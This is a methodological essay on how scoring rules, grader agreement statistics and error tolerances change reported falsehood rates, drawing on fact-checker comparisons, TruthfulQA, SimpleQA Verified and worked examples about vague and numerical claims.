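Fine's formal answer is to repeat the construction. One chooses a sharpening, then a set of sharpenings to count as admissible, then a set of such sets, and so on. A claim is true if it is true however one makes these choices. Fine admits that people's intuitions run out after two or three levels. He suggests getting a firm notion of truth by treating every doubtful borderline case as a clear borderline case. An auditor who does this will include the doubtful cutoff and report 8% to 13%. If she also reports the narrower range, readers can see how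 much of the width comes from that cutoff.

The strict and tolerant theory doesn't avoid this problem. Cobreros and colleagues assume that it is always definite whether two cases are similar enough, so borderline cases have sharp limits too. They say they deal only with the first level of vagueness.

### A cutoff that is nowhere in particular

Every sharpening of "large" has some number where a city with that many people is large and a city with one person fewer isn't. So "there is an exact cutoff for 'large'" is supertrue. But the number differs from one sharpening to the next, so "the cutoff is 300,000" isn't supertrue, and neither is the same claim about any other number. This looks like cheating, because if something exists, we expect to be able to say, at least in principle, which thing it is.

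Fine replies with a comparison to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing on a river bank, and someone says, "Either John went to the bank or he didn't." The sentence is true whether "bank" refers to a river or to money, but the first half is true in the river sense and the second half in the money sense. Similarly, each sharpening makes a different number the cutoff, but this doesn't mean that the word has a precise boundary.

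The comparison shows that the logic is consistent, but the result is still strange, and falsehood rates have the same problem. In the example with eight "large" and seven "not large" claims, "at least 12 of the 100 claims are false" is supertrue, but only five particular claims are false on every reading. When two witnesses contradict each other, people also know that one of them is wrong without knowing which, but more evidence could settle it. Here no evidence could, because neither group of claims is false on every reading.

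Fine has since proposed a different theory, in which vagueness concerns a range of cases rather than any single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his later work as a challenge to the possibility of a borderline case. If he is right, the auditor can't defend a verdict of "neither" on one city alone.

If an auditor only wants a rate, it matters little that she can't name all the false claims. She can report that 12% or 13% of the claims were false, depending on what counts as large. But if she has to publish a list of errors, or a regulator wants to impose a fine for each one, only five claims belong on the list. She can add a separate entry saying that the speaker called some cities large and others of the same size not large, which is inconsistent wherever one draws the line.

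## Whether graders agree on how true a claim is

Scoring a claim "mostly true", or 0.6, records more detail than scoring it only true or false. But the extra detail is useful only if another grader would give the claim about the same score. Otherwise, a difference between two speakers' scores may just mean that different people graded their claims.

Suppose one grader thinks a claim is about 78% true and another thinks it is about 82% true. If they have to choose between true and false, they agree. If they have five grades of equal width, with the top one starting at 80%, they give different grades. On a scale from 0 to 100 they also give different scores, but the scores show that they are only four points apart. Longer scales therefore produce more disagreements even when the graders' opinions are equally close, so simply counting disagreements makes long scales look worse than they are.

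### Correcting agreement for chance

Graders also agree on some claims by luck. Suppose graders A and B check the same 100 claims, and each marks 80 of them true and 20 false:

| | B says true | B says false |
|---|---|---|
| A says true | 70 | 10 |
| A says false | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 claims, which sounds good. But two people who each marked 80% of claims true at random would both say "true" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both say "false" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from there towards full agreement:

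κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If A and B had each marked half of the claims true and still agreed on 80% of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Chance agreement is higher when both graders mark most claims true, so audits of accurate speakers tend to produce low kappas even when the graders agree on most claims.

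In the example, both graders report a falsehood rate of 20%, but they agree on only 10 of the 30 claims that at least one of them marked false. Readers can't see this disagreement from the rate alone, yet it means that the list of false claims depends heavily on who did the grading.

Plain kappa treats "true" against "mostly true" as just as bad as "true" against "false". So does Fleiss's kappa, a version for three or more graders. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance between scores into account, and it also works for any number of graders:

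α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the analyst measures disagreement by the squared distance between scores, a four-point difference between two graders on a 100-point scale barely lowers their measured agreement.

### Fact-checkers who rate the same claims

Professional fact-checkers have published graded verdicts for years. PolitiFact rates statements on six levels, from "true" through "mostly true" and "half true" to "pants on fire", and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives misleading statements one to four Pinocchios. These outlets sometimes check the same statement, so researchers can compare their grades.

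Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact's and the *Washington Post*'s ratings of statements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. According to Wikipedia's *Fact checking*, she sampled 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, with only 77 statements in common. The Washington Stand, a Christian news and commentary site, reports that the two outlets gave 49 of the 77 (64%) the same rating on a five-point scale, and that kappa was 0.47. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 31%.

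Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, note that the outlets in Lim's study agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between. Their own study is much larger. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site best known for checking rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, and used software to find pairs that check the same claim in slightly different words. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a match, 521 had the same rating in both places, or 69.6%. They then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

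| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire" | 98 |
| The two outlets focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact to check was different | 57 |
| Snopes checked too early and rated the claim "unproven" | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the two outlets agree closely, with one real conflict in 749 claims. This shows how rarely one outlet calls true what the other calls false, but an auditor who wants to use graded scores needs to know whether both would give the same grade. The 57 mismatched pairs and the 13 early verdicts don't show how consistently people grade, so she can leave them out. The outlets then agree on 521 of the remaining 679 claims, or 77%. If she also leaves out the 98 disagreements that come from differences between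 the rating systems, which a shared scale would prevent, they agree on 521 of 581, or 90%.

The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss. One claim was that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. The outlets agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the office budgets were relevant to the claim.

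Merging grades helped surprisingly little. When Lee and colleagues combined "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", the number of matching verdicts rose from 521 to 556, so only 35 of the 228 disagreements were between neighbours of that kind. These percentages also include agreement by chance, which may be considerable because both outlets mostly check claims that turn out to be false. (Two graders who each marked 85% of claims false at random and the rest true would agree on about 75%.)

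The two studies report similar raw agreement, 64% and 70%, but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Lim counted every difference in grade and corrected for chance, whereas Lee and colleagues looked for a reason behind each difference and counted only the unexplained ones as conflict. The claims also differ, since candidates choose their words carefully and often say things that are partly true, while many of the rumours that Snopes checks are made up.

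Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found both patterns when they compared how the *Post* and PolitiFact rated the same set of statements from Donald Trump's first term as president. The outlets agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was false or misleading. The second finding is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the *Post*'s database contained only false and misleading statements, and the main comparison used only the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. The researchers partly made up for this by searching the *Post*'s list for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true".

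The outlets in these comparisons used different rating systems and instructions, so some disagreement was inevitable. But graders can also disagree when they rate the same material for the same study. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles. The Washington Stand reports that all three gave the same rating to only 49.3% of the articles, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.38. A whole article gives graders more to disagree about than a single claim, which may explain some of the disagreement.

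A fact-checker's standards can also change. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, described rating as an editorial method rather than a scientific one and warned that editors' judgement may gradually shift. Such a shift can distort an audit that compares this year's falsehood rate with one from five years ago, even if the same person graded both.

### The same statements on 3, 6 and 101 levels

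Comparing outlets can't isolate the effect of the scale's length, because outlets differ in too many other ways. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues varied the scale in an experiment that kept the statements the same. Soprano describes it in detail in his doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025).

About 600 Americans, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged 180 statements by politicians that professional fact-checkers had already rated. PolitiFact had rated 120 of the statements, and the fact-checking unit of the Australian broadcaster ABC had rated the other 60. One group used three levels (false, in between, true), another used six levels like PolitiFact's, and the third moved a slider from 0 to 100, which gives 101 levels. Ten people judged each statement on each scale, giving 5,400 judgements. Everyone had to supply a web page as evidence, and the search engine they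 used hid the professionals' verdicts.

Agreement among these workers was poor on all three scales, even those with fewer levels. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 for every scale and both sets of statements, which is barely better than chance. Soprano also converted the scores from each scale to the others to see whether the number of levels caused the disagreement, but alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15.

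The averages were more useful than this suggests. If individual errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the Spearman–Brown formula from the theory of testing estimates by how much. For *k* graders whose single scores have a reliability of *r*, the reliability of the average is

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If we treat alpha as a rough value for *r*, an alpha of 0.1 gives 10 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.53 for ten workers. Soprano also found that scores for the PolitiFact statements on one scale correlated with scores on another at only 0.55 to 0.6, and concluded that people judge the same statement differently depending on the scale. But different people used each scale, and with averages this noisy, scores from two groups using the *same* scale would probably have correlated at about 0.5 as well.

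Scale length also made little difference to how well the averages matched the professionals' ratings. On all three scales, statements the professionals rated higher generally got higher averages, but the workers could hardly tell "pants on fire" from "false", and neighbouring PolitiFact grades mostly didn't differ by more than chance would explain. So a crowd of ten can't reliably place a statement on one of six levels. When Soprano merged PolitiFact's six grades into two, though, the workers' averages separated the truer half from the falser half on every scale, which suggests that a crowd that size can tell mostly true statements from mostly false ones.

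Only 25% of the people who started the slider version finished it, compared with 35% for the three-level version, and 22% failed the built-in quality checks, compared with 12%. People using the slider also mildly preferred round numbers. Multiples of ten made up 35% of their scores, although they are only 11 of the 101 positions, and 23% of scores were exactly 0, 50 or 100. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a grader who gave a 70 deliberately chose it over 68.

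The experiment suggests that an auditor with a fixed budget should pay for more graders per claim before adding more grades. It doesn't show that trained graders would disagree as much as these workers did. But Allen and colleagues found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of lay people matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other, so the professionals' ratings are also an imperfect standard.

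One reason for the noise may be that a single score has to cover several faults. Someone who gives a statement 60 out of 100 might think it slightly wrong, vague, or correct but missing important context. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had people judge the same 180 statements on seven questions, including whether each statement was correct and whether it was precise "as opposed to vague". They report that the answers carried independent information. For an audit of inexact claims, scoring "wrong" and "vague" separately seems more useful than using a longer scale that combines them.

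### TruthfulQA's thirteen labels

Graders can score how true a claim is by choosing verbal labels instead of numbers. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. A grader picked one of 13 labels for each answer, and the researchers had already assigned each label a score between 0 and 1. "Mostly true", for example, was worth 0.9.

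Without such a table, two graders with the same opinion of an answer might score it differently, because one takes "mostly true" to mean 0.9 and the other 0.7. The table removes that difference, but the graders still have to choose the same label. For their main results, Lin and colleagues used a cutoff to turn the scores back into true or false, so it rarely mattered whether a grader chose "true" or "mostly true", but it still mattered a great deal if graders chose labels on opposite sides of the cutoff.

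The table also makes the numbers look more meaningful than they are. If a grader labels an answer "mostly true" because it gets one detail wrong, its score of 0.9 is only a convention for how much that detail should count. The answer doesn't have a 10% chance of being false, although Lin and colleagues say that one can read a score as the probability that the answer is true.

Lin and colleagues did all the grading themselves, so they asked two outsiders to check their work. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false reference answer, and disagreed with the researchers about which was true on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. These checks measure whether outsiders accept the reference answers, but not whether two people would pick the same one of 13 labels, which is harder.

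They also trained a language model to grade answers, using about 22,000 answers marked true or false. On answers from models not seen in training, its verdicts matched the human ones 90% to 96% of the time. This was an early sign that models could take over true-or-false grading, but it is little evidence of whether they could assign finer grades, because the training labels didn't include any.

### When a model grades the same answer twice

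Many benchmarks of factual accuracy, including SimpleQA, use a language model as the grader, and it may not always give the same response the same grade. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues partly tested this by having the old grader mark each response ten times with added randomness.

Four patterns recurred among the responses with the most inconsistent marks. Some responses gave approximate numbers, such as 180 stars an hour against a reference of 200. Others were correct but added information or corrected something in the question. In the other two patterns, where the response was either that the information doesn't seem to exist or a partial refusal, the grader's marks differed on whether the model had attempted an answer. For instance, asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, a model replied that the show never gives the number but that he had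 clearly been there a very long time. Since a falsehood rate leaves out unattempted questions, disagreement about whether a question was attempted changes both the number of false claims and the number of claims that the auditor divides by.

Haas and colleagues deliberately picked the worst cases, and the added randomness made the grader less consistent than it would be in normal use. The test therefore shows which answers the grader marks inconsistently, but not how common they are. If the grader marks a response correct with probability *p* and otherwise incorrect, two separate runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 82% if *p* is 0.9 and 50% if *p* is 0.5.

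Random inconsistency in a grader affects a falsehood rate less than a consistent difference between graders does. Suppose a grader decides 30 of 1,000 answers as if by coin flip. The share it marks incorrect will typically vary by about 0.3 percentage points from run to run, because the coin flips mostly cancel out. Now suppose instead that those 30 answers give approximate numbers, which one grader always rejects and another always accepts. Their rates will differ by 3 points. Each grader would give the same grades on a second run, so an auditor who only reruns one of them will not discover the difference.

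### Strict and lenient graders for numbers

One might expect graders of plain numbers to disagree mainly about the tolerance. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, found that the trouble starts earlier, when the grader has to work out which number is the answer. They ran an AI system for data analysis on 153 problems with a single numerical answer. Its output is a mixture of code, tables and commentary, so they tried several ways of grading it:

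- The strict grader is an ordinary program. It finds the part of the output that seems to contain the answer, takes the number there that is closest to the reference value, and accepts it if it is within 2%.
- A simpler version of the strict grader always takes the last number in the output.
- The lenient grader passes everything that the strict one accepts. It gives the rest to a language model, which reads the whole output, decides what the answer is, and accepts it if it is within 3%.

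One person then read every transcript, applied the same 3% tolerance, and found that 72 of the 153 answers matched the reference value. The kappas in the table follow from Zheng and Hsu's counts:

| Grader | Matching answers it accepted | Wrong answers it accepted | Agreement with the person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | 19 of 72 | 0 of 81 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Strict, answer region | 62 of 72 | 0 of 81 | 93% | 0.87 |
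| Lenient | 70 of 72 | 0 of 81 | 99% | 0.97 |

The two strict graders have the same tolerance, but one of them misses most of the correct answers. In one problem, the system correctly computed a probability of 0.61 and then printed part of a large data table. That grader extracted the number 2 from an instruction in the code to round to two decimal places, and marked the answer wrong. On another run of the same problem, the output was slightly different and the grader passed it. Widening the 2% tolerance would not have helped, though an auditor who saw only the verdicts might have tried it.

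These kappas are probably a little too high, because the person who read the transcripts could see the automated grades and used the lenient grader's tolerance. The strict grader has the reference value when it chooses among the numbers in an output, which helps it find the right one but could easily lead it to accept a wrong answer. It accepted none here, but an output full of numbers could contain one that is close by accident.

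### What a written rule settles

With *SimpleQA Verified*'s new ranges, two graders who both read the answer as 180 have no reason to score it differently. Haas and colleagues also wrote a rule for vaguer answers. If the reference answer is 120,000 and the range is 118,000 to 122,000, the grader must mark "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted. Without this rule, a grader could reasonably mark "more than 50k" correct because it is true, or incorrect because it doesn't give the number. Fixed scores for verbal labels, as in TruthfulQA, and a single list of categories for all graders remove other differences of this kind.

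Rules like these don't help when graders disagree about what the speaker claimed. The one contradiction that Lee and colleagues found concerned a column by the politician Ben Carson, who wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both rated the claim that Carson wanted to strip illegal immigrants who vote of their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "mostly true". PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it "mostly false". A table of scores would not have resolved this, because the two fact-checkers had read the same sentence differently. Requiring graders to write down the exact claim before grading it would at least have shown where they disagreed.

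A tolerance also doesn't help when two correct methods give different answers. In one of Zheng and Hsu's problems, the system reported a p-value (a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) of 0.006, but the reference value was 0.012. The system had tested for an effect in one direction only, while the reference answer allowed for both, which doubles the p-value. The graders will all agree that this answer is wrong, although a statistician might want to know whether the question specified the test.

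Perfect agreement is easy to get if the rule is crude enough. If the instructions allow a 5% error, every grader will accept any figure within 5% as the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle. If they set the cutoff for a large city at 300,000 people, every grader will call a city of 299,999 "not large". In both cases the person who wrote the instructions has made the disputed judgement, and the graders only apply it. A high kappa shows that the graders followed the same instructions, but not that the instructions were right.

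## How much the scoring rule changes the falsehood rate

Two auditors can publish different falsehood rates for the same text because they chose different scoring rules, even if every grader follows their instructions perfectly. The size of the difference depends on how many claims get different verdicts under the two rules.

### Ten claims under six rules

Suppose an encyclopedia entry on an invented port city makes these ten claims:

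| | Claim | Record | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city has 14 libraries | 14 | 0 |
| 2 | The council has 61 members | 60 | 1.7% |
| 3 | The trams serve 212 stops | 148 | 43% |
| 4 | The city has 350,000 inhabitants | 352,418 | 0.7% |
| 5 | The harbour bridge is 400 metres long | 437 metres | 8.5% |
| 6 | About 900 people work at the port | 934 | 3.6% |
| 7 | About 2,000 ships call each year | 2,180 | 8.3% |
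| 8 | The town hall opened on 4 May 1931 | 5 May 1931 | – |
| 9 | The city is large | 352,418 inhabitants | – |
| 10 | The airport is close to the centre | 22 km away | – |

Most of the rules cover only some of these claims, so the auditor has to fill the gaps. Here is how she does it:

- Under strict truth, the two "about" claims pass, because "about" makes a small difference literally acceptable.
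- The fixed band is 5%, and dates must match exactly.
- Partial credit falls in a straight line to zero at an error of 10%. The date gets two of its three parts right and earns two thirds.
- None of these rules, nor the one that reads precision off the wording, deals with "large" or "close". For all four she adds one cutoff for each word, 300,000 inhabitants and 15 km.
- For degrees of truth and for truth on every reading, she scores the figures and the date by their wording. She accepts five cutoffs for "large", from 100,000 to 500,000 inhabitants, and five for "close", from 5 to 25 km. The city is large on three of its five and the airport is close on one. She uses these shares, 0.6 and 0.2, as the degrees of truth.

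The next table gives the amount that each claim adds to the count of false claims:

| Claim | Strict truth | Wording | 5% band | Partial credit | Degrees of truth | Every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Libraries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 Council | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 Tram stops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 Inhabitants | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 Bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
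| 6 Port workers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 Ships | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 Town hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 "Large" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 or 1 |
| 10 "Close" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 or 1 |
| Rate | 60% | 40% | 50% | 46% | 42% | 30% to 50% |

The same entry's falsehood rate ranges from 30% to 60%, depending on the scoring rule. (The 46% is an average loss of credit, so it isn't strictly a falsehood rate.) Only two claims, those about libraries and tram stops, get the same score under all six rules.

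I picked these ten claims to make the rules disagree, and a real text would contain many more that are plainly right. If the ten were mixed with 90 claims that pass under every rule, the falsehood rates would range from 3% to 6%. One auditor would still report twice as many falsehoods as another.

The scoring rules can't be ranked in one order of strictness that holds for every claim. The 5% band passes the claim about the council's 61 members, which the wording rule fails, but fails the claims about the bridge and the ships, which the wording rule passes. The two rules therefore disagree about three claims, although their falsehood rates differ by only one claim in ten. A 1% band would give a falsehood rate of 70%, higher than the rate under strict truth, because a grader applying a percentage ignores the word "about" and fails the claim about the 900 port workers.

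### Twenty answers in SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues measured what their switch to acceptable ranges did to a model's score. On the 1,073 questions that they had before the final cut to 1,000, the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. This simplifies to

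F1 = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the final 1,000 questions. If it attempted about the same share of the 1,073, a rise of 1.9 points means that about 20 more answers counted as correct, and the falsehood rate would have fallen by about 1.9 points.

That change is modest, but it is about as large as the 2.1-point rise in F1 when Haas and colleagues removed 101 questions with ambiguous or disputed non-numeric answers.

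The 1.9-point gain also came from a small part of the benchmark. Most questions ask for names, places or dates, and only 96 of the numeric ones got a range of roughly 1% or 5%. If nearly all of the gain came from these 96, about a fifth of the answers to them changed from incorrect to correct. The result of an audit made up entirely of such questions might therefore have changed by about 20 points. An auditor can't apply the 1.9-point figure to her own material without knowing what share of her claims are numeric claims of this kind.

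Unlike the falsehood rate, F1 also penalises a model for declining to answer. On the final benchmark, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and had an F1 score of 28.3%, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5. Their falsehood rates were nearly equal, at 45.9% and 46.2%.

### A reversed ranking in TruthfulQA

A change of rule can also reverse the order of two models. The clearest example is from 2021 and concerns models that are now of historical interest only. Lin and colleagues report both the average of TruthfulQA's truth scores and the share of answers that count as true with a cutoff of 0.5. These are some of the results:

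| Model | Average truth score | Answers counted as true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 0.586 | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 175B, chat prompt | 0.467 | 47.5% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 0.408 | 58.0% |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.386 | 54.0% |
| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 0.351 | 35.7% |
| UnifiedQA 770M | 0.351 | 49.7% |

The number after each model's name is its size in parameters. UnifiedQA 60M, a model tuned for answering questions, is roughly three thousand times smaller than GPT-3. GPT-3 with the chat prompt has a higher average score than UnifiedQA (0.467 to 0.408) but a smaller share of true answers (47.5% to 58.0%). An auditor who used the cutoff would report falsehood rates of 52.5% for GPT-3 and 42.0% for UnifiedQA.

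Averaging scores and counting answers above a cutoff can rank two models differently. Suppose two models give ten answers each. The first gives five answers that score 1 and five that score 0. The second gives six that score 0.6 and four that score 0. The first model has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.36, but the second has more answers above the cutoff, six against five. The cutoff counts each 0.6 as fully true, which raises the second model's score but doesn't change the first's.

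UnifiedQA must have given many of these middling answers. Its answers averaged 0.408, and 58.0% of them passed the 0.5 cutoff. Even if every failed answer scored zero, the passing ones averaged at most about 0.70 (0.408 ÷ 0.580). Raising the cutoff to 0.9 would have lowered the pass rate to at most 45%, since a higher rate would have pushed the average above 0.408.

The last two rows of the table are more striking than the reversal. GPT-3 with the long-form prompt and UnifiedQA 770M have the same average score, but their shares of true answers differ by 14 points. GPT-3 with the helpful prompt and UnifiedQA 60M have the same share of true answers but very different average scores.

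TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as true, so it also reports the share of answers that were both true and informative. GPT-3 is ahead again on this third measure, with 23.3% for the chat prompt against 8.0% for UnifiedQA 60M.

TruthfulQA's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful, doesn't depend on the rule, however. In each of the four families tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest on both the average and the cutoff. The reversals involving GPT-3 and UnifiedQA are between families whose answers differ in form. Models within a family tend to go wrong in similar ways, so changing the rule affects them about equally.

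### When the models keep their order

Two studies from 2026 found that the width of the tolerance made no difference to the ranking. Yang and Wang multiplied every tolerance in their harder set of mechanics problems by factors from 0.25 to 10. Between one and five times the original tolerance, no pair of models changed places. Ran and colleagues call their 5% limit a plateau, meaning a stretch where moving the limit hardly changes the score. They regraded six models' answers to 670 atmospheric science problems from another benchmark:

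| Model | Correct within 5% | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Making the tolerance four times as wide raised the scores by 1.9 to 3.4 points and did not change their order. Ran and colleagues reasonably conclude that most failures were mistakes in the derivation, which would count as wrong under any sensible tolerance.

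A change of scoring rule reverses the order of two models only if it helps the lower-ranked one more than the other by at least the gap between them. The order held here because the largest difference between any two models' gains was 3.4 − 1.9 = 1.5 points, and the closest two models started 3.4 points apart. In TruthfulQA, the cutoff added about 17 points to UnifiedQA 60M's average and less than one point to that of GPT-3 with the chat prompt. The gap between them was only about six points, so their order changed.

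Scores can change a lot while the ranking stays the same. In Yang and Wang's study, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 25 problems under the original tolerance and 17 when the tolerance was five times as wide, so its failure rate fell from 48% to 32%. It still didn't overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 15 under the original tolerance and so must have gained at least two. With only 25 problems, the 95% interval around Sonnet 5's original score runs from 33% to 70%, so sampling error could have moved the score more than the wider tolerance did.

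The regrading by Ran and colleagues also covers only error limits of 5% and above. Their table shows that few answers are wrong by 5% to 20%, but it doesn't show how many answers graded as correct are off by 1% to 5%. An auditor who wanted to tighten the limit to 1% would need that number.

In both studies, another choice mattered more than the tolerance. Ran and colleagues found faulty reference answers or questions in 19 of the 67 templates behind the 670 problems. Dropping those templates raised the models' scores by 6 to 18 points, several times as much as the wider tolerance did. Letting the models pick from four options instead of calculating an answer raised their scores by 30 to 45 points, partly because they could guess.

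In Yang and Wang's study, the falsehood rate depends on which part of a reply counts as the claim. They gave models mechanics problems they had deliberately made impossible, and each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. A grader who reads only the status would count all 12, or 13% of the replies, as false claims to have solved the problem. But according to AI raters who read the full replies, all 12 mentioned the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected version of the problem. A grader who accepts that explanation as part of the claim might count none of the 11 as false.

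### Rule choice and sampling error

A ranking can survive a change of rule, but certification usually depends on the falsehood rate itself. Suppose a model has a true falsehood rate of 2% under some rule, and an auditor checks 1,000 independent claims. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the rate in such a sample and the true rate, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points

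So if she finds 20 false claims, she can report a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%.

Now suppose that 3% of the claims would change verdict under another, equally reasonable rule. For example, 30 rounded figures might be off by between 1% and 5%, so they pass with a 5% band and fail with a 1% band. With the 1% band she finds 50 false claims, and her interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%. If a regulator certifies models with a falsehood rate below 3.5%, the model clearly passes with the 5% band and clearly fails with the 1% band. Both results look statistically secure because each interval accounts only for sampling error.

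The difference of 3 points is almost seven times the standard error. Checking 10,000 claims would shrink the standard error to 0.14 points, but the two rules would still give falsehood rates about 3 points apart.

The rates differ less if verdicts change in both directions, as they did for the council, the bridge and the ships. If 20 claims go from true to false and 10 go from false to true, the rate rises from 2% to 3%. That increase is still more than two standard errors, and the two lists of false claims would differ by 30 entries.

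Whether 3% is realistic depends on the model and the material. In the regrading by Ran and colleagues, between 3% and 7% of the answers that failed at a 5% tolerance passed at 20%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on *SimpleQA Verified*, my estimate of 20 answers is about 4% of those marked incorrect. If a model with a falsehood rate of 2% had the same proportion of near misses among its errors, the choice of scoring rule would change its rate by about 0.1 percentage points, well below the standard error.

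I doubt that the proportion stays the same, though. A model that is right 98% of the time presumably avoids most of the gross errors that weaker models make, so near misses may well be a larger share of its errors. Four of Claude Sonnet 5's 12 failures became passes when the tolerance widened. An auditor who wants to certify a very accurate model therefore has to measure the proportion on that model's own claims.

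### Reading a tolerance sweep

She can do so with a tolerance sweep, which means scoring the same claims at a series of tolerances:

1. Record the size of every claim's error once.
2. Choose tolerances on both sides of the one she intends to use.
3. Count the claims whose error is larger than each tolerance.
4. Compare the counts.

An evaluator who wants the falsehood rate at several tolerances doesn't have to question the model again, but if her grader returned only "correct" or "incorrect", she has to regrade every answer at each tolerance.

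Here are two invented audits of 1,000 numerical claims each:

| Tolerance | False claims, model A | False claims, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52 | 23 |
| 1% | 50 | 22 |
| 2% | 24 | 21 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 19 | 19 |
| 20% | 18 | 18 |

At a 5% tolerance, both models have a falsehood rate of 2% and the same standard error, but they differ elsewhere in the sweep. The drop in false claims between two rows is the number of claims with errors between those tolerances. Between 1% and 5%, model A has 30 such claims, or 3 points, so the choice of rule matters more than sampling error. Model B has only two, or 0.2 points, which is less than half the standard error.

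The table also shows why the auditor has to try both tighter and looser limits. From 5% upwards, the two models have identical counts, and model A's count seems stable. That stable range ends at 2%, and she would miss the steep change if she tried only looser limits.

A tolerance sweep also has a sensible upper limit. In Yang and Wang's problems, for example, the textbook shortcuts all miss at least one number by more than 10%. A tolerance well above 10% would start to pass answers reached by a wrong method, and a rising score would no longer mean that the grader was accepting harmless rounding.

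A falsehood rate that stays the same across a range of band widths can still depend on the other choices in the scoring rule. For the ten claims about the port city, a fixed band of any width from 3.7% to 8.2% gives a falsehood rate of 50%, but strict truth gives 60% and the wording rule gives 40%. An auditor has to test the other choices separately, by changing one at a time and counting the verdicts that change. Allowing dates to be off by a day would pass the claim about the town hall and lower the rate from 50% to 40%. Moving the cutoff for "large" from 300,000 to 400,000 inhabitants would instead raise it to 60%.

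## Small errors that matter and answers shaped to fit the tolerance

A tolerance sweep shows how many verdicts depend on the width of the band, but not which small errors matter. Suppose a referendum is valid only if at least half of the electorate votes. Turnout was 49.8%, but a news site reports 50.3%. The relative error is 1%, so the claim passes with a 5% band, yet it leads readers to believe wrongly that the result is valid. In most other elections, the same error would make no difference.

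Cases like this suggest that the tolerance for error should depend on the stakes. An error is material if it could affect the decision of someone relying on the claim. Materiality differs from severity, which Evans and colleagues use to mean how far a claim is from the truth. The error in the turnout figure is material even though the figure is very close to the truth.

### A 4% error in a company's accounts

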